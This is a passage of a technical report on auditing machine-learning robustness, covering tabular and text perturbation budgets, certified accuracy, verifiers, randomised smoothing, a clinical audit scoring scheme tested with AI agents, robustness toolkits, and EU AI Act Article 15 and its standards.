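Going from 4/255 to 16/255 raises the ℓ∞ score by 17 points and lowers the score on unforeseen attacks by almost five. An auditor who tested only ℓ∞ attacks would therefore rank these two networks wrongly for every other purpose. ℓ2 training generalized best, and adding ℓ∞ examples doubled the compute for a gain of 0.2 points. Each attack had to produce one randomly chosen wrong class, which is harder than producing any wrong class, so the underlying accuracies are probably too high.

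### Budgets for tables and text

An ℓ∞ budget suits pixels because they all use the same scale. A loan application might list an age of 40, an income of 30,000 and a marital status. With ε = 0.1 on the raw values, an attacker could change the age by up to five weeks and the income by up to ten cents. If the auditor first rescales each column to run from 0 to 1, the same ε allows changes of about seven years in age and, if the highest income on file is a million, 100,000 in income. Rajhans and Khawarev measured changes in standard deviations, which puts the columns on a common scale but doesn't ensure that a change is plausible.

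Categories fit even less well. Software usually gives each category its own column, with a 1 for the one that applies and 0 for the rest. Changing "married" to "single" moves two columns by 1, so an ℓ∞ budget below 1 forbids it but can still permit a person who is 0.9 married and 0.1 single. *Crafting Imperceptible On-Manifold Adversarial Attacks for Tabular Data* (2025) notes that a single norm either nearly rules out changes of category or has to be so loose that it allows disproportionately large changes.

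In *Realistic Robustness Evaluation of Tabular Data Driven Models* (2026), an attack designed for images was run on network traffic records and put values as high as 247,739 into a feature whose columns can only hold 0 or 1. Such records can't occur, so counting them as successes would overstate the model's weakness. A constrained version of the attack kept the records valid and took little extra time.

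Auditors of tabular models therefore replace or supplement the norm with rules. *FraudBench* (2026), a benchmark for financial models, lists the main kinds: fields that can't change, valid ranges, exactly one category at a time, and relations between columns. Suppose an interest-free loan of 12,000 runs for 24 months at 500 a month. An attack that raises the loan to 13,200 must also raise the payment to 550, or the bank's software would reject the record. The rules should also reflect what the attacker controls, since an applicant can misstate the purpose of a loan more easily than a date of birth on an identity card. *TabAttackBench* (2025) also measures how close an altered record is to the original, how many fields differ, and how well the altered record fits the data's distribution.

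Words are discrete, so an auditor cannot change one by an arbitrarily small amount. The auditor can instead limit how many characters or words change, or use paraphrases, but someone has to check that the meaning stays the same, because deleting a single word such as "not" can reverse the correct label.

*The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) describes a workaround called safeNLP. Its designers took sentences such as medical questions to a chatbot and generated variants with typing errors, changed words and paraphrases. A language model turned each variant into a list of 30 numbers, and the designers drew the smallest box containing each sentence's variants. A verifier then has to prove that a small classifier gives the same label everywhere in the box. The proof covers every point in the box, but some of those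 points may match no sentence, and a paraphrase that nobody generated can lie outside it.

### A bound from the other side

Attacks only bound robust accuracy from above. Certification bounds it from below. Certified accuracy is the share of inputs for which somebody has proved that the model's answer is correct throughout the budget, which gives

certified accuracy ≤ robust accuracy ≤ accuracy under attack

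Melis, Martínez Del Rincón and Sharma (2026), in *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation*, give both ends for a CIFAR-10 network with an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255. Converted to counts, their percentages divide the 10,000 test images like this:

| Result | Images |
|---|---|
| Proved robust | 3,584 |
| Neither proved robust nor fooled | 85 |
| Fooled by AutoAttack | 1,700 |
| Misclassified before any attack | 4,631 |

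Robust accuracy is therefore between 35.84% and 36.69%. Clean accuracy is 53.69%, so the true accuracy drop is between 17.00 and 17.85 points. With a 20-point limit on the drop for these images, the network passes, and no future attack within the budget can change that result.

Melis and colleagues trained this network partly to imitate an adversarially trained one of the same design, which has 73.55% clean accuracy and 41.99% under AutoAttack. The adversarially trained network fails the 20-point limit because its accuracy drops by at least 31.6 points, although it may well be the more accurate of the two under attack. They put its certified accuracy at about zero because their verifier proved none of the first ten images within 1,000 seconds each. Ten images are weak evidence for that figure. If the verifier could prove a quarter of all images within that time, it would still prove none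 in a sample of ten about 6% of the time. A low certified accuracy may also reflect the limits of the verifier rather than a fault in the network.

### How a verifier works

Take a network with one input x and a margin of

m = ReLU(x) + ReLU(1 − x) − 0.85

For x between 0.4 and 0.6, the two units always add up to 1, so the margin is always 0.15 and the label is right. Interval bound propagation, the simplest relaxed method, computes a range for each unit separately. Both ranges are 0.4 to 0.6, so the method bounds the sum between 0.8 and 1.2, which gives a lowest possible margin of −0.05. It can't certify the input because it doesn't account for one unit falling as the other rises.

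Branch and bound fixes this by splitting the range of x in two. For x between 0.4 and 0.5, the ranges are 0.4 to 0.5 and 0.5 to 0.6, and the lowest margin is 0.05. The other half gives the same result, which completes the proof. Practical verifiers often split on whether a ReLU unit is on or off, and they use tighter bounds than plain intervals.

A relaxed method is fast but may fail to certify a robust input. An exact, or complete, method always reaches the right answer given enough time, but that time can grow exponentially with the number of units. Training can make the proofs easier. The network that Melis and colleagues certified was trained to keep its interval bounds tight as well as to resist attacks, which helps explain why it lost almost 20 points of clean accuracy.

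Ladner and colleagues report results from α,β-CROWN for six similarly trained networks. This verifier, which won the 2026 competition, had up to 1,000 seconds per image. The last column adds the unfinished images to the certified ones, assuming that the verifier settled all the others.

| Dataset, budget and network | Clean | Certified | Unfinished | Highest possible robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
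| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | 83.54% | 66.04% | 6.58% | 72.62% |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255, wide | 85.37% | 60.28% | 14.33% | 74.61% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 57.19% | 35.49% | 1.34% | 36.83% |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255, wide | 41.89% | 28.35% | 4.01% | 32.36% |

The wide network at 2/255 has the lower certified accuracy but could still be the more robust of the two. Across all six networks, 2,994 of 60,000 checks didn't finish, and those alone used about five weeks of computing time.

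Certified networks remain far behind the best adversarially trained ones on CIFAR-10 at 8/255. The highest certified accuracy that Melis and colleagues list is 40.39%, for a specialised design, while the RobustBench leader scored 73.71% under AutoAttack. Network size also limits certification. For one benchmark in the 2026 competition, the designers cut two CIFAR-10 vision transformers to at most 76,000 parameters because such networks are hard to verify.

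Verifiers have bugs too. In the competition's main track, α,β-CROWN solved 3,164 of the 3,373 problems and had one answer recorded as wrong or lacking a valid counterexample, while NeuralSAT had 94. A false proof is usually found only if another tool produces a counterexample, so the true counts could be higher. Troxell, Alexandr and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-Testing Neural Network Verifiers with Provably Robust Instances*, built networks that are robust by construction and used them to find a bug and several problems with numerical tolerances in popular verifiers. Proofs also often assume exact arithmetic, but the deployed network rounds every result, so an image very close to a decision boundary can get different labels on different hardware.

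### Networks with limited sensitivity

A cheaper approach is to design the network so that its scores can't change quickly. If the scores as a whole move by at most L times the ℓ2 size of a change to the input, L is called a Lipschitz constant. The label is then safe within a radius of

(highest score − second-highest score) / (L√2)

With scores of 3.0 and 1.6 and L = 1, the radius is 0.99. *Lipschitz Thinking* (2026), a review of ten years of this work, notes that the certificate requires only one forward pass. The difficulty is getting a small L. Multiplying the layers' constants gives a valid upper bound on L, but for ten layers with a constant of 2 each, that bound is 1,024, which shrinks the radius to 0.001.

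Designers therefore build every layer with a Lipschitz constant of at most 1. In *LipNeXt*, Hu, Hu and Fredrikson (2026) scaled such networks to between one and two billion parameters on ImageNet, and raised certified accuracy at an ℓ2 radius of 1 by up to 8% over earlier Lipschitz networks. This method can certify much larger models than a complete verifier can, but an auditor can't usefully apply it to an ordinary, already-trained network.

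### Randomised smoothing

Randomised smoothing works with any classifier because it only requires running the classifier. The smoothed classifier makes many copies of an image, adds random Gaussian noise to each, runs the original classifier on them and returns the most common label. In *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019) show how to use the smoothed classifier to certify an image.

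1. Choose the noise level σ, run the original classifier on 100 noisy copies and note the most common label.
2. Run it on 100,000 new noisy copies and count how often that label appears.
3. From the count, compute p, a lower bound on the label's true probability under noise, with 99.9% confidence.
4. If p is above one half, return the label with an ℓ2 radius of R = σΦ⁻¹(p), where Φ⁻¹ is the probit function. Otherwise abstain.

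Line 2 uses new copies because choosing the label and estimating its probability from the same copies would bias the estimate upwards. If about 90,300 of the 100,000 copies are labelled "cat", p is 0.90. With σ = 0.5, the radius is 0.5 × 1.28 = 0.64. With only 1,000 copies and the same share labelled "cat", p falls to about 0.87 and the radius to 0.56.

The formula comes from the worst classifier that fits the count. Cohen and colleagues show that this classifier is linear, with a boundary perpendicular to the attacker's perturbation. Moving the image a distance d towards the boundary lowers the label's probability from p to Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − d/σ), where Φ is the standard normal cumulative distribution function. The probability stays above one half as long as d is less than σΦ⁻¹(p). Ford and colleagues' formula for the distance to an error has the same form, but Cohen and colleagues' result holds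 for any original classifier because it concerns the vote.

The guarantee therefore applies to the smoothed classifier, not the original. The original may misclassify the clean image, or a point very close to it, even when the smoothed classifier's vote is correct. A company that certifies the smoothed version but deploys the original has no guarantee for the model it deploys.

Voting takes extra time when the model is deployed, and the classifier sometimes abstains. On ImageNet, a prediction from 100 copies took 0.15 seconds, and the classifier abstained on 12% of images. With 10,000 copies, it abstained on 1%. Certification took 15 seconds per CIFAR-10 image and 110 seconds per ImageNet image on a 2018 graphics card, so certifying the full CIFAR-10 test set would take about 42 hours. Each certificate also has up to a 0.1% chance of being wrong, so up to ten in 10,000 could be false on average.

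More noise allows larger certified radii but lowers accuracy. With σ = 0.25, Cohen and colleagues certified 49% of 500 ImageNet photographs at a radius of 0.5, and clean accuracy was 67%. With σ = 1.0, they certified 12% at a radius of 3.0, and clean accuracy was 44%.

The number of copies also caps the radius. Even if all 100,000 get the same label, p is only 0.99993 and the radius is 3.8σ, or 0.95 when σ = 0.25. This cap explains a sudden drop in the MNIST results in *Robustifying Diffusion-Denoised Smoothing Against Covariate Shift* (2025), where one method certifies 96.9% of digits at a radius of 0.75 and none at 1.00. The test can't certify a radius of 1.00 with these settings, so the zero doesn't mean that the classifier fails there.

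Noise usually ruins the accuracy of a classifier trained on clean images, so Cohen and colleagues trained theirs on noisy ones. More recent work removes the noise with a diffusion model, a kind of image generator, before classifying the image. *Adaptive Diffusion Denoised Smoothing* (2025) combines a diffusion model with a pretrained ImageNet classifier that is 88.6% accurate on clean photographs. The guarantee covers the whole system, including the added noise, the diffusion model and the vote.

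### What an ℓ2 certificate covers

An ℓ2 radius is hard to compare with the usual ℓ∞ budget. If an attacker changes all 3,072 values of a CIFAR-10 image by the same amount, the ℓ2 length of the change is √3,072, or about 55, times that amount. The radius of 0.64 therefore guarantees robustness only to ℓ∞ changes of up to about 2.9/255 (0.64/55.4 = 0.0116). On a 224 × 224 colour photograph, a radius of 0.5 covers ℓ∞ changes of up to 0.33/255, which is less than one step on the usual 0–255 colour scale.

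The certificate doesn't cover the one-pixel shift either. Moving a vertical black-and-white edge by one pixel in a CIFAR-10 image changes 32 pixels in all three colour channels, an ℓ2 distance of √96, or about 9.8, which is 15 times the certified radius. Verifiers can handle some movements directly, but only over very small ranges. In one benchmark that Ladner and colleagues describe, the verifier must prove that a classifier of indoor objects keeps its label when the camera moves by about a hundredth of a millimetre or turns by 0.00025 degrees.

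## Complete audits, their software and the legal requirements

Eniolade's clinical audit, from July 2026, covers every step from a written specification to a verdict. AI agents, language models that write and run code by themselves, are meant to carry it out, because few hospitals employ anyone who could. The auditor runs FGSM and three other tests, combines the results into a score out of 100, and labels the model "production", "conditional" or "not recommended".

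### A clinical audit from specification to verdict

The audit covers two prediction tasks. The first is to predict whether a tissue sample is cancerous, using the Wisconsin breast cancer dataset, which has 30 measurements from microscope images for each of 569 samples. The model is trained on 455 samples and tested on 114. The second task is to predict death in hospital, using MIMIC-IV, which contains the records of intensive-care patients at a Boston hospital. The model uses eight features, such as heart rate, temperature and age, and has 57,839 records for training and 12,395 for testing.

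Eniolade trained three models on each dataset:

- a logistic regression with no defence
- a random forest of 100 trees with Platt scaling, which adjusts the predicted probabilities to match observed frequencies
- an XGBoost model "hardened" by training on FGSM examples

The audit measures AUROC instead of accuracy. AUROC is the chance that the model gives a randomly chosen patient with the condition a higher risk score than a randomly chosen patient without it. A perfect model scores 1.0 and random guessing scores 0.5.

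The FGSM test has four steps.

1. Fit a logistic regression to 30% of the training data, as a surrogate for models without usable gradients.
2. Draw 100 test patients and compute the model's AUROC on them.
3. Move every feature by ε, following the sign of the surrogate's gradient. Here ε is 0.15 in the raw units of the breast-cancer data and 0.05 standard deviations for the intensive-care data.
4. Compute AUROC again and subtract the fall from 1.

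The three other tests also produce a number between 0 and 1.

| Component | Weight | What the auditor measures | Component score |
|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM resistance | 35% | d, the fall in AUROC | 1 − d |
| Membership inference resistance | 25% | a, the accuracy of an attack that guesses whether a patient was in the training data | 1 − 2(a − 0.5) |
| Calibration | 20% | e, the average gap between predicted probabilities and observed frequencies | 1 − 12e |
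| Boundary attack resistance | 20% | s, the average number of small steps towards a patient of the opposite class before the prediction changes, up to 100 | s/100 |

The final score is the weighted sum times 100. A model needs 80 for "production" and 65 for "conditional". Eniolade's reference results are:

| Model | FGSM | Membership | Calibration | Boundary | Score | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
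| Breast cancer, logistic regression | 0.004 | 0.991 | 0.622 | 0.974 | 56.84 | not recommended |
| Breast cancer, random forest | 0.521 | 1.000 | 0.399 | 1.000 | 71.21 | conditional |
| Breast cancer, hardened XGBoost | 1.000 | 0.983 | 0.544 | 0.999 | 90.41 | production |
| Intensive care, logistic regression | 0.767 | 0.965 | 0.000 | 0.232 | 55.60 | not recommended |
| Intensive care, random forest | 0.324 | 1.000 | 0.748 | 0.416 | 59.60 | not recommended |
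| Intensive care, hardened XGBoost | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.446 | 0.440 | 77.71 | conditional |

### Testing the "production" verdict

The hardened breast-cancer model scores 90.41 points, of which 35 come from a perfect FGSM component and 55.41 from the other three components. Its verdict would drop to "conditional" if the FGSM component fell below (80 − 55.41)/35 = 0.70, and to "not recommended" below (65 − 55.41)/35 = 0.27.

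Eniolade gives two possible reasons for the perfect component. Adversarial training may have made the model resistant, or the surrogate may never have found a harmful direction, so that the perturbations were no better than noise. Eniolade acknowledges that the audit can't distinguish between them, but later treats the result as confirmation that the defence works.

There is some evidence for each. The same kind of surrogate attack cut the random forests' AUROC by 0.479 and 0.676, so it can find harmful directions against at least some tree ensembles. But the hardened models lost almost nothing. With 100 patients, AUROC compares at most 50 × 50 = 2,500 pairs, so each pair that changes order moves it by at least 0.0004. A component of 1.000 therefore allows a net loss of at most one pair, and even good defences usually lose more than that under attack.

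Eniolade's six models don't include an ordinary XGBoost model, which would have been a useful control. If it also scored close to 1.0 under this attack, the surrogate would be at fault. A gradient-free attack would also help, such as the Square Attack that revealed the XGBoost phishing detector's vulnerability in the FGSM section. Eniolade suggests reporting the surrogate's AUROC on clean data. That would reveal a very poor surrogate, but a logistic regression can classify the breast-cancer samples almost perfectly and still have gradients that point in the wrong direction for attacking a tree ensemble.

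Eniolade writes that a model scores near 0 on the FGSM component if its AUROC falls from 1.0 to 0.5, the level of guessing. But the formula gives 1 − 0.5 = 0.5, which is worth 17.5 points. The hardened breast-cancer model would still score about 73 and be rated "conditional" if the attack reduced it to guessing. A model with the same drop and perfect scores on the other three components would get 82.5, enough for "production".

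A model scores near 0 only if it ranks patients backwards, as the breast-cancer logistic regression did when its AUROC fell close to 0 after the attack. If the formula were 1 − 2d instead, a model whose AUROC fell from perfect to chance would score 0. The breast-cancer random forest's score would also drop from 71.2 to 54.4, changing its rating from "conditional" to "not recommended".

All three breast-cancer models score at least 0.974 on the boundary test, which means that nearly every walk took all 100 steps without changing the prediction. The specified step size of 0.05 must be a fixed length, because if it were 5% of the distance to the other patient, the walk would arrive after 20 steps and the score would be about 0.2 or lower. At that fixed length, 100 steps cover only 5 units. The raw measurements include cell areas that differ by hundreds of units between samples, so most walks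 stopped far short of the other patient.

On the intensive-care data, which Eniolade had standardised, the same test gives 0.232 to 0.440. If the hardened breast-cancer model had scored 0.440 on this test, its total would have been 79.2 and its verdict "conditional", even with a perfect FGSM component. Raw units also distort the FGSM test. An ε of 0.15 is larger than the whole range of the average smoothness measurement (about 0.05 to 0.16) but barely changes an area measurement.

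Eniolade takes the weights and verdict bands from a companion preprint by the same author, who derived the weights with clinical informatics practitioners, compliance professionals and security researchers. Eniolade calls for independent validation. Equal weights of 25% would leave all six verdicts unchanged, although the breast-cancer logistic regression would come within 0.3 points of "conditional". The verdicts therefore depend less on the weights than on how the auditor measures each component.

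A weighted sum also lets one strength make up for an unrelated weakness. Every model scores at least 0.965 for membership inference, so this component adds 24 to 25 points to each total and barely separates the models. A model with an FGSM component of 0 and perfect scores elsewhere gets exactly 65 and is rated "conditional". Requiring a minimum score for each component would prevent this.

### Letting AI agents run the audit

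Eniolade gave the audit to three language models in June 2026. Each model had a command line, the trained classifier, the patient data and instructions with pseudocode for every test, but no working code. It could run up to 40 commands. Each model audited each of the six classifiers three times.

| Agent | Fully correct audits | Average commands | Cost of 18 runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 18 of 18 | 4.7 | $12 |
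| GPT-4.1 | 18 of 18 | 10.4 | $8 |
| GPT-4o | 11 of 18 | 16.9 | $27 |

GPT-4o's success rate was 61%, with a 95% interval of 39% to 80%. In five runs it stopped before writing a report, in one it submitted an empty file, and in one it combined correct components into a total of 34.84 instead of 56.84. This version of GPT-4o dates from November 2024 and GPT-4.1 from April 2025, so neither is a good guide to current agents.

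An audit counted as fully correct if its total was within 5 points of Eniolade's reference and each component was within 0.10. That tolerance is wide enough for a score in the wrong verdict band to count as correct. For example, an agent could have reported 82 for the hardened intensive-care model, whose reference score is 77.71, and still received full marks. Claude and GPT-4.1 were never more than 0.9 points off, partly because both usually chose the random seed that Eniolade had used.

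These results show that an agent can carry out a fully specified audit for less than a dollar. Claude took about 25 minutes to audit all six classifiers. But the marking rewarded agreement with the specification, so an agent that corrected the step length in the boundary test would have lost marks.

### What the available tools run

Most auditors start from existing software instead of writing each test. Four toolkits cover different parts of the work.

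**AI Verify** is a testing program with plugins from the AI Verify Foundation, which Singapore's government set up. Its *Image Corruption Toolbox* applies 19 corruptions: three kinds of noise, six kinds of blur, seven digital changes such as brightness and compression, and three weather effects (rain, fog and snow). Each has five severities, which makes 95 altered versions of the test set. The user supplies the images and a file of correct labels. The plugin reports accuracy at every severity, starting with the unaltered images, and draws line charts with sample pictures.

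This avoids the averaging that can hide a collapse at one severity. The plugin's results contain no verdict, so the auditor must set the limit. The one random seed a user can set, 10 by default, controls only which pictures the report displays. The plugin includes no gradient attacks.

The **Natural Robustness Toolkit (NRTK)**, from the software company Kitware, simulates the physics of a camera as well as the weather. An auditor can set the sensor's bit depth, the vibration of its mount or the turbulence of the air, and so test a camera before it is built. In *How to Stress-Test Your AI Models Without Collecting New Data*, RichardWebster and Veenhuis demonstrate the toolkit on an object detector for drones. They first run the evaluation with haze set to zero, to check that an unaltered image gets a perfect score. They then test 30 levels of haze and 15 different numbers of water droplets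 on the lens.

The detector's score fell almost linearly as the haze thickened, reaching zero at a haze factor of about 2.5. Small and distant objects had already disappeared at about 1.0. The decline was more erratic with droplets, because the result depends on where they land. RichardWebster and Veenhuis therefore advise repeating the droplet test with several random seeds, though their own demonstration uses one.

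The demonstration uses a single photograph and compares the detector's output with its own output on the clear image, so the score measures consistency rather than accuracy. A pedestrian the detector missed in clear weather doesn't count as an error, and a false detection counts as correct as long as it persists. RichardWebster and Veenhuis say the detector kept finding nearby objects for longer because a depth map thickens the fog towards the horizon, but their code never supplies a depth map, so the fog is uniform. Nearby objects probably stayed detectable for longer because they look larger. For a real audit, RichardWebster and Veenhuis recommend using a much broader set of images and treating field data as the standard, with simulation as a supplement.

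The **Adversarial Robustness Toolbox (ART)** is a library, started by IBM, that supplies attacks such as FGSM and PGD along with defences. The user has to choose the attack and its settings and compare the result with a limit, so ART alone is not a complete audit. According to *AUTO-ART* (Talluri, 2026), it also doesn't screen a model for gradient masking before an attack.

**Auto-ART.** Talluri's own framework adds that screening. It includes more than 50 attacks and 28 defences, and begins with two quick checks:

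- the Robustness Diagnostic Index (RDI), which estimates robustness without an attack, from how well the network's internal features separate the classes
- a first-order stationarity test, which looks for signs of gradient masking

It then attacks the model under several norms, with rotations and with semantic changes, and reports the worst case. Talluri found that the worst-case robustness of leading CIFAR-10 models was up to 23.5 points below their average across the attacks.

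Auditors can use the quick checks to set priorities but not to replace the attacks. Talluri reports that 92% of the masking warnings were correct, but that figure doesn't cover masked models that passed without a warning. RDI's ranking has a Kendall correlation of at least 0.81 with AutoAttack's, so the two rankings order up to about one pair of models in ten differently. RDI is about 30 times faster than PGD, but its developers tested it only on convolutional networks, an older design than the transformers behind many current models.

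The paper's claims about earlier work also need checking. The paper states that AutoAttack lowered the published results by more than 10 points in most cases, but Croce and Hein found a drop that large for 13 of 49 models.

| Tool | What it changes | What it reports | What the auditor must add |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Verify's image plugin | 19 corruptions at five severities | accuracy at each severity | attacks and a limit |
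| NRTK | weather, lens and sensor conditions | a score at each strength | a realistic range and field data |
| ART | attacks with chosen budgets | altered inputs | masking checks and a limit |
| Auto-ART | more than 50 attacks under several norms | worst case and masking warnings | attacks designed for the model |

Auto-ART also maps its test results to parts of the EU's Artificial Intelligence Act and two sets of American guidelines. This mapping can help a company organise its evidence, but it doesn't establish compliance with the Act's robustness rules, which set no numerical threshold.

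### Article 15 of the EU AI Act

The AI Act, which the EU adopted in 2024, sets its strictest technical rules for high-risk systems, such as those used in hiring, credit assessment, policing and medical devices. Article 15 deals with accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. For an auditor, it has four main requirements:

- The system must reach an "appropriate level" of all three and keep it throughout its life.
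- The provider must state the system's accuracy, and the measures used, in the instructions for use.
- The system must be as resilient as possible to errors, faults and inconsistencies in itself or its surroundings.
- It must resist attempts by outsiders to change its behaviour. Where appropriate, the provider must take measures against adversarial examples, which the Act describes as inputs designed to make the model err.

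Article 15 does not specify a minimum accuracy, a perturbation budget, a list of attacks or a maximum accuracy drop, so a 5-point limit and Eniolade's 80-point threshold have no legal standing under it. The article instead requires the European Commission to encourage the development of benchmarks and measurement methods. *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025) aims to support that work by connecting the Act's legal terms with those of machine-learning research.

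Researchers call resistance to PGD attacks "adversarial robustness", but the Act places deliberate attacks under cybersecurity and uses "robustness" mainly for accidental faults. If a company gives its noise and blur results to one team and its PGD results to another, the teams may be working to different paragraphs of the Act and different standards.

*Lost in Vagueness* (2025) argues that a robustness requirement has to specify which aspect of performance should stay stable, under which perturbations and in what setting. The use case, the data and the model determine which perturbations matter. In its request to the standards bodies, the Commission recognised that providers need a range of technical options, but the planned standards are meant to cover every sector and don't yet specify robustness requirements in this much detail. The paper therefore proposes several layers of standards,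 so the general rules can be adapted to context.

### American and international documents

In 2025 the US standards agency, NIST, published a taxonomy of attacks and mitigations (AI 100-2e2025), which Talluri calls the authoritative one. A taxonomy helps an auditor write a threat model and see what an audit leaves out. Eniolade's audit covers adversarial examples and one attack on privacy. Eniolade says it omits data poisoning, in which an attacker tampers with the training data, and model extraction, in which an attacker copies the model.

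The international ISO/IEC 24029 series on neural networks is closer to the practice of testing. Part 1, *Artificial Intelligence (AI) -- Assessment of the robustness of neural networks* (2021), is an overview. According to the scope that CEN-CENELEC lists for its European adoption, Part 2 explains how to select, apply and manage formal methods for proving robustness, the approach behind the verifiers in the previous section. Part 3, on statistical methods, was still an ISO/IEC draft for comment in December 2025. The series covers how to assess robustness, but a company that follows it still has to decide how much robustness is enough.

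### European standards and the new dates

Harmonised standards are supposed to supply the details of Article 15. Two European bodies, CEN and CENELEC, write these standards at the Commission's request, and the Commission checks each one against the Act after it is published. If the Commission accepts a standard and cites it in the EU's Official Journal, companies that follow it get a presumption of conformity, as the European Commission's *General FAQ* explains. This means regulators start by assuming that these companies comply. Following a draft does not give a company this presumption.

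On 19 October 2026, the Commission announced the citation of EN 18286, the first AI Act standard to reach that point (Ingenieros.es, *La Unión Europea publica la primera norma armonizada*). The standard covers quality management, not robustness.

**Robustness and accuracy.** The draft standard prEN 18229-2 was to cover both robustness and accuracy. Its comment period under the title "Accuracy and robustness" closed on 6 January 2026, according to ISS's *AI trustworthiness framework*, in the Serbian standards catalogue. The committee has since moved accuracy to Part 4 and robustness to Part 5, and StandICT.eu's *AI trustworthiness framework* now gives Part 2 the title "Transparency". DIN's *AI trustworthiness framework*, in the German catalogue, gives 4 August 2026 as the start of the robustness project and lists no draft.

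The old number, prEN 18229-2, can still mislead readers. AESIA, Spain's AI supervisor, lists it as a key reference in its robustness guide, which is a non-binding aid until harmonised standards are available. A reader who looks up the number today may find a standard about transparency. DIN's entry for Part 2 combines the old title with a summary about transparency.

The draft standard prEN 18282, *Artificial intelligence – Cybersecurity specifications for AI Systems*, covers adversarial examples and supports the part of Article 15 on attacks. CEN-CENELEC opened the draft to formal comment on 7 May 2026 and plans to publish the standard on 12 January 2027. The draft defines an adversarial example as an input with a "small perturbation" that leads to significantly different and unwanted behaviour. Unlike the definition researchers use, this one doesn't require the change to be deliberate,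 and it sets no numerical limit for "small".

The draft has a chapter on testing, with clauses on choosing relevant attacks, designing the tests and stating what the attacker knows. The clause on acceptance criteria takes up less than a page, so it can hardly contain separate numerical limits for many kinds of system. The introduction lets providers replace a technique that isn't reasonably attainable with another measure if they justify the choice in the technical documentation. It also states that the standard gives no guarantee against all possible attacks.

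**Postponed obligations.** The rules for high-risk systems were due to apply from 2 August 2026. In June 2026 the EU adopted an amendment, the Digital Omnibus on AI, that postponed them. European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) gives the delayed standards as one reason, along with delays in setting up national authorities and procedures for checking compliance. The amendment came into force on 27 July 2026, as National Law Review reported. The new dates, which Leaseurope, a trade body for the leasing industry, also lists, are:

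| High-risk system | Rules apply from |
|---|---|
| Stand-alone, for example in hiring or credit assessment | 2 December 2027 |
| Built into a product under EU safety law, for example a medical device | 2 August 2028 |

A mortality predictor like Eniolade's would probably fall under the later date if its maker sold it as a medical device.

The robustness standard may not be ready for the first deadline. According to DIN, work on Part 2 started in September 2025 and its draft is due in January 2027, about 16 months later. At the same pace, a draft of Part 5 would appear in December 2027, when the stand-alone rules begin to apply. The final text and the Commission's review would still have to follow. The committee could be faster this time because it can reuse what it wrote on robustness for the old Part 2.
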